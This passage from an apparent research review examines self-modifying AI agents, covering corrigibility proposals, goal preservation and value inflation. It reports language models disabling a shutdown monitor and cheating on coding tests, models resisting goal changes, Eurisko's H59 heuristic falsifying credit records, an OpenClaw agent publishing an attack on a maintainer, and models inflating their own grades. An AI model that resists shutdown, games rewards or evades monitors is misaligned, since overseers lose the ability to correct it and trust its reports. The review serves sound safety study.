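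There is little evidence on how real systems behave over long series of rewrites. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, lists the preservation of goals over longer sequences of updates as an open question for language-model systems. The nearest evidence comes from long tasks. A familiar calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step, so an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete 50 steps about 61% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such tasks, calls this kind of calculation a useful null model, not a confirmed law. In the studies it covers, runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and failures cluster at particular stages. Those agents were not rewriting themselves, but the finding is a reason not to treat the smooth curve from 0.01 to 10 as a forecast.

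### Updates that all pass the test

A self-improving system often adopts a change because it raised a test score. If the test is flawed, the system can adopt harmful changes even when it applies the test correctly. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives a simple example of how an error can become entrenched. An agent builds reusable skills on an inaccurate summary, and the apparent success of those skills reinforces the inaccuracy.

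Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that a program that rewrites itself can get worse with every update while its measured score rises. For example, a program might solve ten tasks correctly but miss the time limit on all of them, so it scores 0. The first update makes it solve one task in time but get another wrong, and the other eight stay correct but slow. Its measured score rises to 1, though it now solves only nine tasks correctly. If each later update makes the same trade, a gatekeeper that accepts any update with a higher measured score will accept five in a row, leaving a program that scores 5 and solves only five tasks correctly.

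This is consistent with the constant limit for slightly wrong utility, because the timed score was wrong about the original program on every task. That makes ε as large as it can be, so the limit doesn't rule out any outcome.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally running a test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. The tester would also need a record of the original agent's score on the longer test. After the fifth update, the agent no longer completes any tasks beyond the short time limit, so its results on the two tests match. The tester can then detect the loss only by comparing them with the original's score of 10.

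Repeated updates can be quite safe when they are judged by the right measure. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. The system tests each candidate rewrite on a sample of user tasks. It adopts the rewrite only if the gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh the possible losses on tasks it used to pass, with an allowance for sampling error. Each adopted rewrite then has a guaranteed minimum gain, with a small probability that the guarantee is false.

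Over a series of updates, the guaranteed gains add up, and the total probability of error is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. If a system adopts twenty updates, each with a guaranteed gain of 0.01 and an error probability of 0.001, the total gain is at least 0.2 with a probability of at least 98%. This holds even if later updates depend on earlier ones. The theorem requires the reward and the mix of user tasks to stay fixed, and the system needs fresh reference data after each adoption. The system therefore scores every successor by an outside measure, whereas Tětek and colleagues' theorem constrains only the first agent's choice.

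Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first update is a real gain but leaves the agent with no chance of producing another one that qualifies.

### When feedback stops generalising

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a broader conflict between improving now and learning later. A change that raises performance may also enlarge the range of rules the agent can represent. If that range grows large enough, the agent can fit any feedback it receives without learning anything general from it.

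Suppose an agent sorts numbers into "safe" and "unsafe" by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. With a polynomial of degree 1, it can cut the number line only once. It can match any labels on two numbers, but not on three, because it can't put an unsafe number between two safe ones. With a polynomial of degree d, it can match any labels on up to d + 1 numbers. That maximum is called the VC dimension, a standard measure of a learner's capacity.

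Suppose people give the agent 20 corrections. If a polynomial of degree 3 fits them all, it has probably picked up a real pattern. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any 20 labels, even ones chosen by tossing a coin, so its fit is no evidence that it will get the twenty-first case right. But raising the degree never makes the best fit to the corrections worse. Wang and colleagues prove that if the agent can always enlarge its model in this way, and its utility includes even a slight bonus for capacity, it will keep doing so without limit.

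*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a condition under which an agent's learning guarantees survive self-modification. For any desired accuracy, such a guarantee gives a number of examples that is enough to reach it, whatever the source of the data, provided the examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. The 2025 version of the paper said that these guarantees survive exactly when there is a finite limit on the capacity of each set of rules the agent can reach. The 2026 version requires a limit on the capacity of all those sets combined.

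The correction matters because an agent that can represent only one rule at a time can still fit anything if it can replace that rule with any other. This is true even though each single-rule set has a capacity of zero.

A coding agent could have the same problem. It might add a repair loop, then a library of templates, then a planner, and then change its rule for deciding which edits to try. Each change improves its results on the visible tests, but together the changes may widen the range of programs it can produce so much that those tests no longer reliably separate good programs from bad ones.

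Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a clear margin and keeps the agent within a family of rules whose capacity was capped in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a set amount. If that amount is 0.02, and the error starts at 0.30 and can't go below 0.10, the agent can make at most ten changes. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can loosen either condition.

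Learning can succeed even when the condition isn't met. Large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory would predict, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Meeting the condition may also offer little assurance, because any computer with a fixed amount of memory can represent only finitely many rules. Its capacity is therefore always finite, but may be vastly larger than the amount of feedback anyone could supply.

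Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that when an agent's capacity outgrows the feedback available, it can treat each correction as a special case. It then behaves properly in every situation that people have corrected and carries on as before everywhere else. This would weaken outside correction, because the agent would still accept corrections but they would no longer change much.

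Their experiment offers only weak support. They trained a small classifier on synthetic data, stopped one copy at a fixed budget and let another continue. Accuracy was almost identical, at 0.917 and 0.915. The same corrective training then improved accuracy on held-out cases by 0.0050 for the first copy and 0.0044 for the second. The reported spreads around these gains were 0.0039 and 0.0033, several times the difference between the gains. Both copies also used the same family of models, so the experiment did not test what happens when capacity grows.

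## When a change of goals is wanted: correction, learning and bargaining

Suppose the designers of a chess agent discover a mistake in its utility function and offer it a corrected one. The function they meant to write assigns a value of 2 to carrying on unchanged and 6 to accepting the correction. The agent's current function assigns 5 to carrying on and 3 to accepting. A realistic agent judges the choice only by its current function, so it refuses the correction.

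More intelligence wouldn't solve this. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts a mistaken goal with a mistaken belief. An agent that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has a reason to improve, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. An agent that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change its goal, even if it understands that its designers wanted something else, because keeping the goal leads to more of these cheesecakes. People sometimes give up an apparently final goal after hearing an argument, but human minds don't separate ends from means as cleanly as the theory does.

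*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it goes along with changes that its creators consider corrections, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist them.

In language models, resistance to such changes depends partly on what the model has learned to identify as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, goal or preferences, without expressing any wishes. They then described a maintainer who proposed changes that would not affect performance. Models trained to identify with their goal rejected its replacement 8 percentage points more often than the original models did. For models trained to identify with their preferences, the increase in rejecting a change to those preferences was 24 points.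 Resistance to other changes mostly fell.

In another scenario, the maintainer wanted to shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy. Models that identified with their goal approved the plan 95% of the time, while the original models approved it 47% of the time. This fits the goal-preservation argument, since the copy would pursue the same goal. But the models were choosing between options in a written scenario, and might act differently if they really controlled their own updates.

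### Agents that steer what they are taught

Everitt and colleagues point out that the problem extends to learning. If each lesson replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, just as it may stop exploring. Designers can avoid this by giving the agent a fixed instruction to do whatever the evidence shows to be right, but it may then have a reason to influence the evidence.

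*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd agent. The agent thinks it equally likely that only cakes are good or that only deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which theory is right.

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, with an expected worth of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. Under its present, undecided values, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, for an average of 1. The agent therefore prefers not to ask. It would ask if it scored each result by the values it would hold after hearing the answer. The cake would then be worth 1 and the deaths 3, for an average of 2.

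This repair leaves a subtler fault. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay undecided until it hears the answer. The agent therefore avoids asking so that it can stay uncertain. If it could make three cakes or one death instead, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 in value to hear the answer. A capable agent could also choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask leading questions.

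Armstrong's solution applies a rule about evidence to values. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's report will convince them of something should believe it today. Likewise, an agent that can predict its future values should already hold them. It can expect an answer to move the probability of the cake theory from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but only if it considers both outcomes equally likely.

The rule must also hold conditional on any fact the agent might learn. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. A reliable source is about to say that the right thing is whichever is harder. The cake theory still has even odds, so the agent satisfies the original rule. But listening would reduce its expected result from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the source. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger rule, and suspected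 that this rule might be too strong to be useful.

### Compensating the agent for a change

Armstrong's other remedy is more direct. The agent follows one utility function, u, until a signal tells it to follow another, v. At that moment its utility becomes

v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u without the change)

Suppose the agent expects 5 from keeping u. If it expects 8 from v, the change is worth 8 − 8 + 5 = 5. If it expects 2 from v, the change is worth 2 − 2 + 5 = 5. Even a switch to "return 1", with an expected value of 10, is worth 10 − 10 + 5 = 5. The agent has no reason to seek or avoid any of these changes. The last two terms are constants once the change has happened, so they don't affect the agent's later choices, and it pursues v as if it always had. Armstrong passes the signal through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, to give the last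 term a definite meaning.

An indifferent agent has no reason to look after the equipment that delivers the signal, so it might dismantle that equipment for parts or build helpers that lack it. It also plans as if its values will never change. Suppose it can collect three diamonds today or five tomorrow, but a signal tonight will make it care only about rocks. It will wait for the five, then collect none because it no longer wants diamonds.

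The subtraction is another weak point. LessWrong's entry *Utility indifference* describes a similar formula that is now believed to be flawed, and advises against ever putting a negative sign in front of a utility function. In Armstrong's version, the agent can't expect to do better than its own forecast. But if a separate program supplied the forecast and the agent could mislead it into forecasting 2 from v instead of 8, the change would be worth 8 − 2 + 5 = 11.

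### Making people easier to please

An agent that learns its values from people may also change those people. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that builds a model of each person and uses these models to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. Its utility is the average rating. If the people of the future do the rating, the agent can raise its score by altering them. Hibbard acknowledges that his own 2001 proposal, which rewarded machines for signs of happiness in faces and voices, had this fault.

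Suppose people would rate their lives at 0.7 if the agent improved medicine, and at 1 if it operated on their brains to make everything please them. The agent would operate because that leads to the higher rating, causing value inflation in the people instead of in the agent. Hibbard proposes having people as they are now rate the future. They might still give better medicine 0.7, but give the operations only 0.1.

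The list of people who count needs similar protection. Hibbard counts only the people alive now, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new ones who are easily satisfied. He also counts anyone who dies as a 0 instead of dropping them from the list. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.6. If the third person died, dropping them would raise the average to 0.85, while counting them as 0 would lower it to 0.57.

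Hibbard does not want to fix people's values forever, though, and asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His agent therefore has to redefine its utility function periodically from people's latest values, whether or not its current function favours this. The agent no longer chooses whether to update, but it may still have a motive to interfere. If it predicts the next update and judges it by its current utility function, it could gain by preventing people from changing their minds.

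### A goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a method for turning almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The designers first choose official channels for updates, including shutdown requests. They then let the agent refuse an update as part of any action, without losing anything by doing so. The agent therefore has no reason to put effort into blocking requests.

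Next, they replace the goal. The new reward for an action is the total the agent would expect under the old goal if it took that action and refused all updates. The agent gets this reward whether it accepts or refuses an update, and gets a small bonus if it accepts. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent considers only the immediate reward. It can still carry out long tasks, because that reward is a forecast of long-term results under the old goal.

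In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent in a grid world earns 32 for reaching a target, with a discount factor of 0.95. On the way, it crosses a tile that has a 90% chance of requesting shutdown, unless it has first pressed a button that disables the tile. Suppose the direct route delays the reward by five steps and the detour to the button by nine. With Hudson's bonus of 8, the options have these values:

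| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 20.2 | 28.2 |

Under the old goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses. If designers only ban refusal, it presses the button, because doing so scores 20.2 instead of 2.5. Under the new goal, it takes the direct route and accepts. A much smaller bonus would also work, since it only has to break the tie between refusing and accepting on the same route. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

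Hudson proves that an agent performs no worse with the new goal than with the old one until the first update request. The proof assumes that the old goal places no value on the agent having that goal, and that the world does not respond to which goal the agent has. If pressing the button carried no penalty, the two routes would tie, so Hudson advises designers to attach at least a small penalty to any interference with updates.

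Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. In tests where only the official shutdown tile was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 92% of runs, about as often as the tile triggered a shutdown request, while ordinary agents accepted in 8%. Agents that could not refuse pressed the disabling button in 80% of runs.

A test with three language models provides weaker evidence. The models could pass a set of coding tests only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt based on the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. But that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, without disabling it, so they may just have been following an instruction. They still cheated about 92% of the time, because the transformation leaves the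 original task unchanged.

### A test for goal tampering

Accepting a change of goal is different from seeking one. Hudson's test for whether an agent seeks a change compares each future in which its goal has changed with an otherwise identical future in which it has kept its goal. If the future with the changed goal has the higher value, the test lowers that value to match the other. If this cap alters the set of best actions, the original goal encourages goal tampering.

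The hedonistic chess agent assigned a value of 10 to the "return 1" command and 5 to keeping its goal. It could make the same good move either way, so the cap reduces the value of the command to 5. The two options now tie, whereas the command was clearly best before, which means that the agent was tampering. The realistic agent valued the command at only 1.4, so the cap has no effect.

The test does not count every action that changes the agent's goal as tampering. Suppose an action that changes the goal is worth 8 and the best alternative is worth 5. If the action would be worth 9 with the goal preserved, the cap leaves its value at 8, and the agent is choosing it despite the change. If it would be worth 6 with the goal preserved, the cap lowers its value to 6. The action is still the best option, so it does not count as tampering, even though the change makes it more attractive.

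Hudson's transformed goals pass the test because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change to the goal comes too late to affect that reward. This holds even if training mistakenly teaches the agent to value the reward number itself, as long as the agent doesn't look ahead. Hudson considers this short-sightedness a reasonable default for a trained network, but does not claim certainty.

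### Changing a goal to make a bargain

An agent may also have good reasons to change its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that it can have such reasons when other agents can see at least part of its utility function and treat it according to what they see.

In one of their examples, an agent promises Alice a reward if she cooperates. Suppose her cooperation is worth 10 to the agent, her refusal is worth 2, and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once Alice has cooperated, rewarding her would only reduce the agent's result from 10 to 7, so it would break its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses, which leaves the agent with 2. Now suppose the agent visibly rewrites its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking promises. Keeping the promise then gives it 7 and breaking it gives 5, so Alice can trust the agent and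 cooperates. The result is worth 7 by the old function as well.

The agent chooses the rewrite using its old function, which scores rewriting at 7 and not rewriting at 2, so this is only an apparent counterexample to goal preservation. The agent can't get the same result by keeping its old function and planning to pay, because Alice responds to the function she sees. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents excludes such cases by assumption. Hudson's test would count the rewrite as tampering, because the advantage disappears if the goal stays the same. The test therefore detects an agent's motive to change its goal, but not whether the change is harmful.

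Miller and colleagues give other examples. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 of a shared $100 can push its partner into accepting $20, though two such agents bargaining with each other would get nothing. An agent that would hate giving in to blackmail is a poor target for it. In each case, the agent would do even better if it could appear to change without actually changing. Others therefore have reason to check its code and suspect a hidden mechanism for switching back.

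A series of such bargains can destroy the goal that justified the first one. In Miller and colleagues' example, an agent that values only paperclips forms an alliance with one that values only thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two equally. This raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 150. The allies unexpectedly meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. War would leave 50 of each item, worth 50 under their shared utility function. Surrender would bring 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips, worth 200. They surrender, and the first agent now works against its original goal.

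The agent followed its current function at each step, but its values still drifted overall. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could protect itself by refusing any later change that its original function would reject. This would also make it a less reliable ally, because its partners could not be sure its new values would last.

### Seeking change and resisting it

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates Soares and colleagues' requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent must shut down when asked, and it must not prevent or cause the request. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown requests. It must otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

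Nayebi argues that no agent maximising a single discounted stream of rewards can meet all five requirements in every environment. The argument uses environments where shutdown brings a reward of 0 forever, while a tampering action fixes every later reward at more than twice the normal maximum. The result assumes a discount factor above 0, so it doesn't cover Hudson's transformed goals.

Nayebi's alternative is to score five things separately: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no task reward can outweigh the safety scores. This agent would have a reason to protect the switch, which Armstrong's indifferent agent lacks. But Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the requirements of corrigibility for a single decision and still do more harm than good on average. To rule this out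 for the five-score design, Nayebi assumes that the overseer always switches the agent off when continuing looks worse, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

A fixed reward for accepting shutdown has to match exactly what the agent expects from carrying on. Suppose the chess agent expects 5. If shutdown gives it 4, it has a reason to disable the button, and if shutdown gives it 6, it has a reason to provoke someone into pressing it. A reward of exactly 5 works only until the agent's prospects change. It will resist shutdown when it is winning and expects 7, and seek shutdown when it is losing and expects 3. Armstrong's compensation avoids both failures by adjusting the reward to the agent's prospects, but it leaves the agent indifferent to whether the button works.

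## Case reports: Eurisko and agents that edit their own character files

Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, could create and change its own rules. One rule it created gained a nearly perfect rating without doing any useful work, which is an early case of value inflation in a real program. Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, covers the episode in one paragraph of *EURISKO* (1983).

### How Eurisko rated its rules

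Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that explored mathematics by modifying existing concepts. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that 62.5% of AM's new concepts were good at first. The share fell below 10% as AM moved from sets to arithmetic, because Lenat had written its heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next, with sets in mind. He therefore designed Eurisko to work on its heuristics too. Each heuristic was a record with labelled slots, like the records for numbers or warships, so one heuristic could examine, alter or create another.

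One slot, called Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000. The energy gun, a weapon in the war game Traveller, started with a Worth of 500. In simulated battles, enough armour made a ship immune to it, and as ships carrying the gun kept losing, its Worth fell to 100. Heuristics also had a Worth. Very general ones, such as "generate and test", seldom produced anything useful and had a low Worth. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred to run heuristics with a higher Worth.

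Another slot recorded which person or heuristic had created each item. Lenat kept these records so that heuristics could search them for patterns, such as how well a new heuristic's attempts had turned out.

This bookkeeping could catch bad rules. Eurisko once loosened a successful heuristic by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version flagged itself as possibly relevant much more often but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each only some chance of being followed, kept detailed records of how they performed, and eventually kept two.

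### The rule that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but at first could not understand what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture had a high worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers". Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, gives a slightly different account, in which the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their creator slots.

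Lenat does not give the formula for assigning credit, but a simple average could give a heuristic a high score for work it did not do. Suppose a heuristic's Worth were the average worth of the conjectures that list it as a discoverer. A heuristic that produced three conjectures, worth 900, 400 and 200, would score 500, while one that added its name only to conjectures worth more than 900 would score above 900 without producing any.

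This is value inflation because H59's rating rose while Eurisko's discoveries got no better. The conjectures may well have deserved their high ratings, but H59 had not found them.

The chess agent that adopts "return 1" replaces the rule that scores its outcomes. H59 kept the scoring rule but falsified the records it used, which is closer to putting fake diamonds in front of a camera. Unlike a hedonistic agent's rewrite, H59 was not planned. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that Eurisko compared futures with and without H59. Eurisko produced the heuristic by experiment, and the result then scored highly in its accounts. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for realistic agents does not protect against this, because it depends on foresight.

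Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This is a step towards an outside measure, though Lenat does not list what the protected code contained. Protecting only the code that calculates credit would not have been enough if heuristics could still write false names in the slots it read.

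Eurisko probably lost little from the protection. Lenat had originally made its control code editable so that the program could improve it, but the program's attempts had always caused bugs.

Other faults had nothing to do with ratings. One heuristic was to delete all machine-created heuristics, and Eurisko happened to pick that heuristic as one of the first to delete. While working on its own programming language, Eurisko also discovered a way to overwrite basic data, which could wreck the system it ran on and would gain it nothing.

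### A test that Eurisko could not edit

In 1981, a fleet designed by Eurisko won a national Traveller tournament, and in 1982 a very different Eurisko fleet won under changed rules. No heuristic could get credit for these wins by editing a record, because the tournaments took place outside the program.

The fleets exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat doubted that much of this applied to real navies, but his goal was to win the tournament, and the fleets won it.

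The victories are weaker evidence of what Eurisko could do alone. Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%. Eurisko therefore never ran for long with only its own accounts to guide it.

### Character files in OpenClaw

Some recent agents use a text file where Eurisko used numbers. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, messaging services, a memory and a scheduler. It stores each agent's personality and values in a file called SOUL.md. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw gives the model this file and several others at every turn, and that the agent can edit all of them, including its own operating instructions.

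OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages such editing with the line "This file is yours to evolve." It also includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change, but the agent could delete that request because it is in the same file. Lenat faced the same problem when Eurisko's heuristics could modify his safeguards.

Changes to a character file can also be harder to notice. Lenat investigated H59 because its score of 999 was remarkable, but an edit to SOUL.md doesn't raise a score. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a system for personal agents, gives the hypothetical example of a code reviewer whose file has drifted until it describes a general assistant. The agent is still called "code-reviewer", so the system keeps sending it code to review and has no way to detect the drift.

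### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required human involvement in new code and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

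Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes the post as a 1,100-word rant meant to shame him into accepting the code. Activity records he compiled show the agent published it 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but a person could still have sent it instructions during that time.

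The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and that it had been told to schedule its own work and blog frequently. By this account, the operator usually sent replies of five to ten words, and neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it is right. The file lacks the rules in OpenClaw's current template to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for and to remember that the agent is a guest in someone's life. It forbids obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information, and explicitly allows everything else.

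### Who wrote the file

Shambaugh noticed that many lines in MJ Rathbun's file resemble AI writing, while others contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them. Some of the AI-like lines may have come from a prompt published in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. Owners can paste the prompt into a conversation to make an agent rewrite its own file. The prompt's instructions on brevity, swearing and calling out bad ideas appear almost word for word in MJ Rathbun's file.

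The prompt also includes an instruction to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook, which might explain the two missing rules. If the operator used the prompt, the agent rewrote its values in one step at a person's request, which would not count as value drift. But the guide has no date, so the prompt may have appeared after the incident.

| Part of MJ Rathbun's file | Evidence of origin |
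|---|---|
| Invitation to update the file | Same wording as OpenClaw's template |
| Brevity, swearing, calling things out | Close match to OpenClaw's rewriting prompt |
| "Scientific programming God" | Grammatical mistake suggests a person |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Spelling mistake suggests a person, but the operator does not know when it appeared |
| "Don't stand down" | The operator does not know when it appeared |

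The lines that seem most likely to have encouraged the attack therefore have the least clear history. The agent didn't clear this up in a blog post about its configuration, where it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." OpenClaw agents start each session afresh and rely on their files for memory, so the agent had no way to know who wrote the file unless it had recorded its edits.

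Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The 75% covers both the case where the operator wrote the file largely as published and the case where it drifted through the agent's own edits, so he gives no separate probability for value drift. He thinks the file is probably a mix of a few lines from the operator and some additions by the agent. He warns that the operator can't be verified and may have invented the file.

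A complete edit history would settle much of this. Shambaugh asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator's post contained only a single version of the file. Keeping such a history is feasible, since Shapira and colleagues charted the edits to the files of one of their own agents.

Even proof that the agent edited its values wouldn't show that the edits caused the attack. Shambaugh suggested in an earlier post that OpenClaw's default values could have been enough to cause it. An agent described as a specialist in scientific coding, and told to be helpful, opinionated and resourceful, might have treated the rejection as an attack on its purpose. The operator also switched between models from several companies, and some may have been more likely than others to write such a post.

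### How the case became evidence of drift

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites Shambaugh for "documented cases of personality drift and emergent hostile behavior" in agents that can edit SOUL.md. This overstates Shambaugh's claim, since he treats self-editing as one possible explanation. Wilson and colleagues denied all thirteen of their own agents write access to the file to prevent such drift. The precaution is reasonable even if the drift is only suspected, but it meant the study could not observe whether agents' values drift when they can edit the file.

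Their results do support another part of the explanation, that the file's contents affect behaviour. They ran each agent for about 400 sessions over a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Among agents using the same model but different character files, posts and comments averaged 9 words for one told to speak rarely and 261 for one designed to explain things. An argumentative agent used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for an agent with the default file.

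The choice of model mattered too. Four agents with the same files but different models averaged between 96 and 216 words. Each configuration had only one agent, so the study can't show how much two identical agents would have differed by chance.

### Frequency and cause

One well-observed case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Shapira and colleagues make this point about security testing, where a single concrete example can demonstrate a vulnerability. H59 shows that a program can inflate a rating without planning to do so. Lenat watched the heuristic at work, so it is also clear how this happened, although the only evidence is his account. MJ Rathbun's attack is public, but what led to it is uncertain.

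Neither case shows how often such things happen. Lenat chose H59 as an example of a strange bug. He reports that about 500 hours of work on mathematics produced 11 valuable new heuristics, but he doesn't say how many heuristics cheated. Wilson and colleagues put the number of verified agents on Moltbook at more than 200,000, but dividing one attack by that number would not give a useful rate, because nobody knows how many of those agents could edit their values, or how many did. An agent that made itself duller or more polite would also be much less likely to attract attention than one that attacked a stranger.

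Other agents with editable files are only roughly comparable to MJ Rathbun. Those that Shapira and colleagues studied could change their instructions, but they rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked people for detailed directions. They also had different tasks and owners, and possibly different models. To find out whether self-editing caused the attack, someone would have to start many copies of the agent with the same model and file, let only half edit the file, and then reject the same code from each.

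## Experiments in which a model supplies its own reward or training data

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting gave copies of the same language models the same tasks and varied whether a model's own grade for its work determined its reward. Other experiments rewarded models for agreeing with themselves or trained them on problems they had invented.

### A model that grades its own answers

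Africa and Ting used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small by current standards, at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training algorithm compared the reward with a running average and made the response more likely if the reward was higher, or less likely if it was lower.

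The reward came from one of three sources:

- Outside reward: the model only answers, and its reward is its measured accuracy.
- Ignored grade: the model answers and then grades its answer from 0 to 1, but its reward is still its accuracy.
- Self-grade: the model answers and grades itself in the same way, and the grade is its reward.

The result was clearest for Llama's summaries. When the reward came from outside the model, reward and accuracy both ended at about 0.20. When Llama graded its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92.

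Control over the reward explains only part of that gap. When the reward ignored the model's grade for itself, the grade still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, so making the grade count toward the reward added about 0.37. If accuracy was again about 0.20 when the reward ignored the grade, the model was grading itself at about 0.75. Making the grade count would then have raised the grades by about 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15.

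The way accuracy is measured may also enlarge the gap between grades and accuracy. A summary's accuracy is its overlap in wording with a reference summary, so even a good summary scores well below 1, and a model that graded a decent summary 0.75 would look overconfident. On film reviews and arithmetic, where answers are clearly right or wrong, grades were close to accuracy or below it when they did not affect the reward. The comparison between conditions is therefore better evidence of inflation than the figure of 0.92 alone.

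### Why the top grade always wins

A short proof in the same paper explains why self-grading should favour inflation. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action, which is always available, secures a reward of 1. Honest work earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1. Taking the first action forever is worth the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). An agent that does honest work now and whatever pays best afterwards can expect at most

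r + γ/(1 − γ)

Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), the manipulating action is ahead by at least 1 − r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the two values are 10 and 9.8. The minimum gap does not depend on the discount factor, so making the agent more or less patient would not help.

In the self-grading experiment, each action consists of a text and a grade. A grade of 1 earns a reward of 1 whatever the text, so it earns more than any honest grade below 1. The proof therefore predicts inflated grades, but not bad answers, because an excellent summary and nonsense earn the same reward when both are graded 1.

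This may explain the results for Mistral, which inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. But in this condition, only the grade counted toward the reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and nothing in the training pushed it to stop answering correctly.

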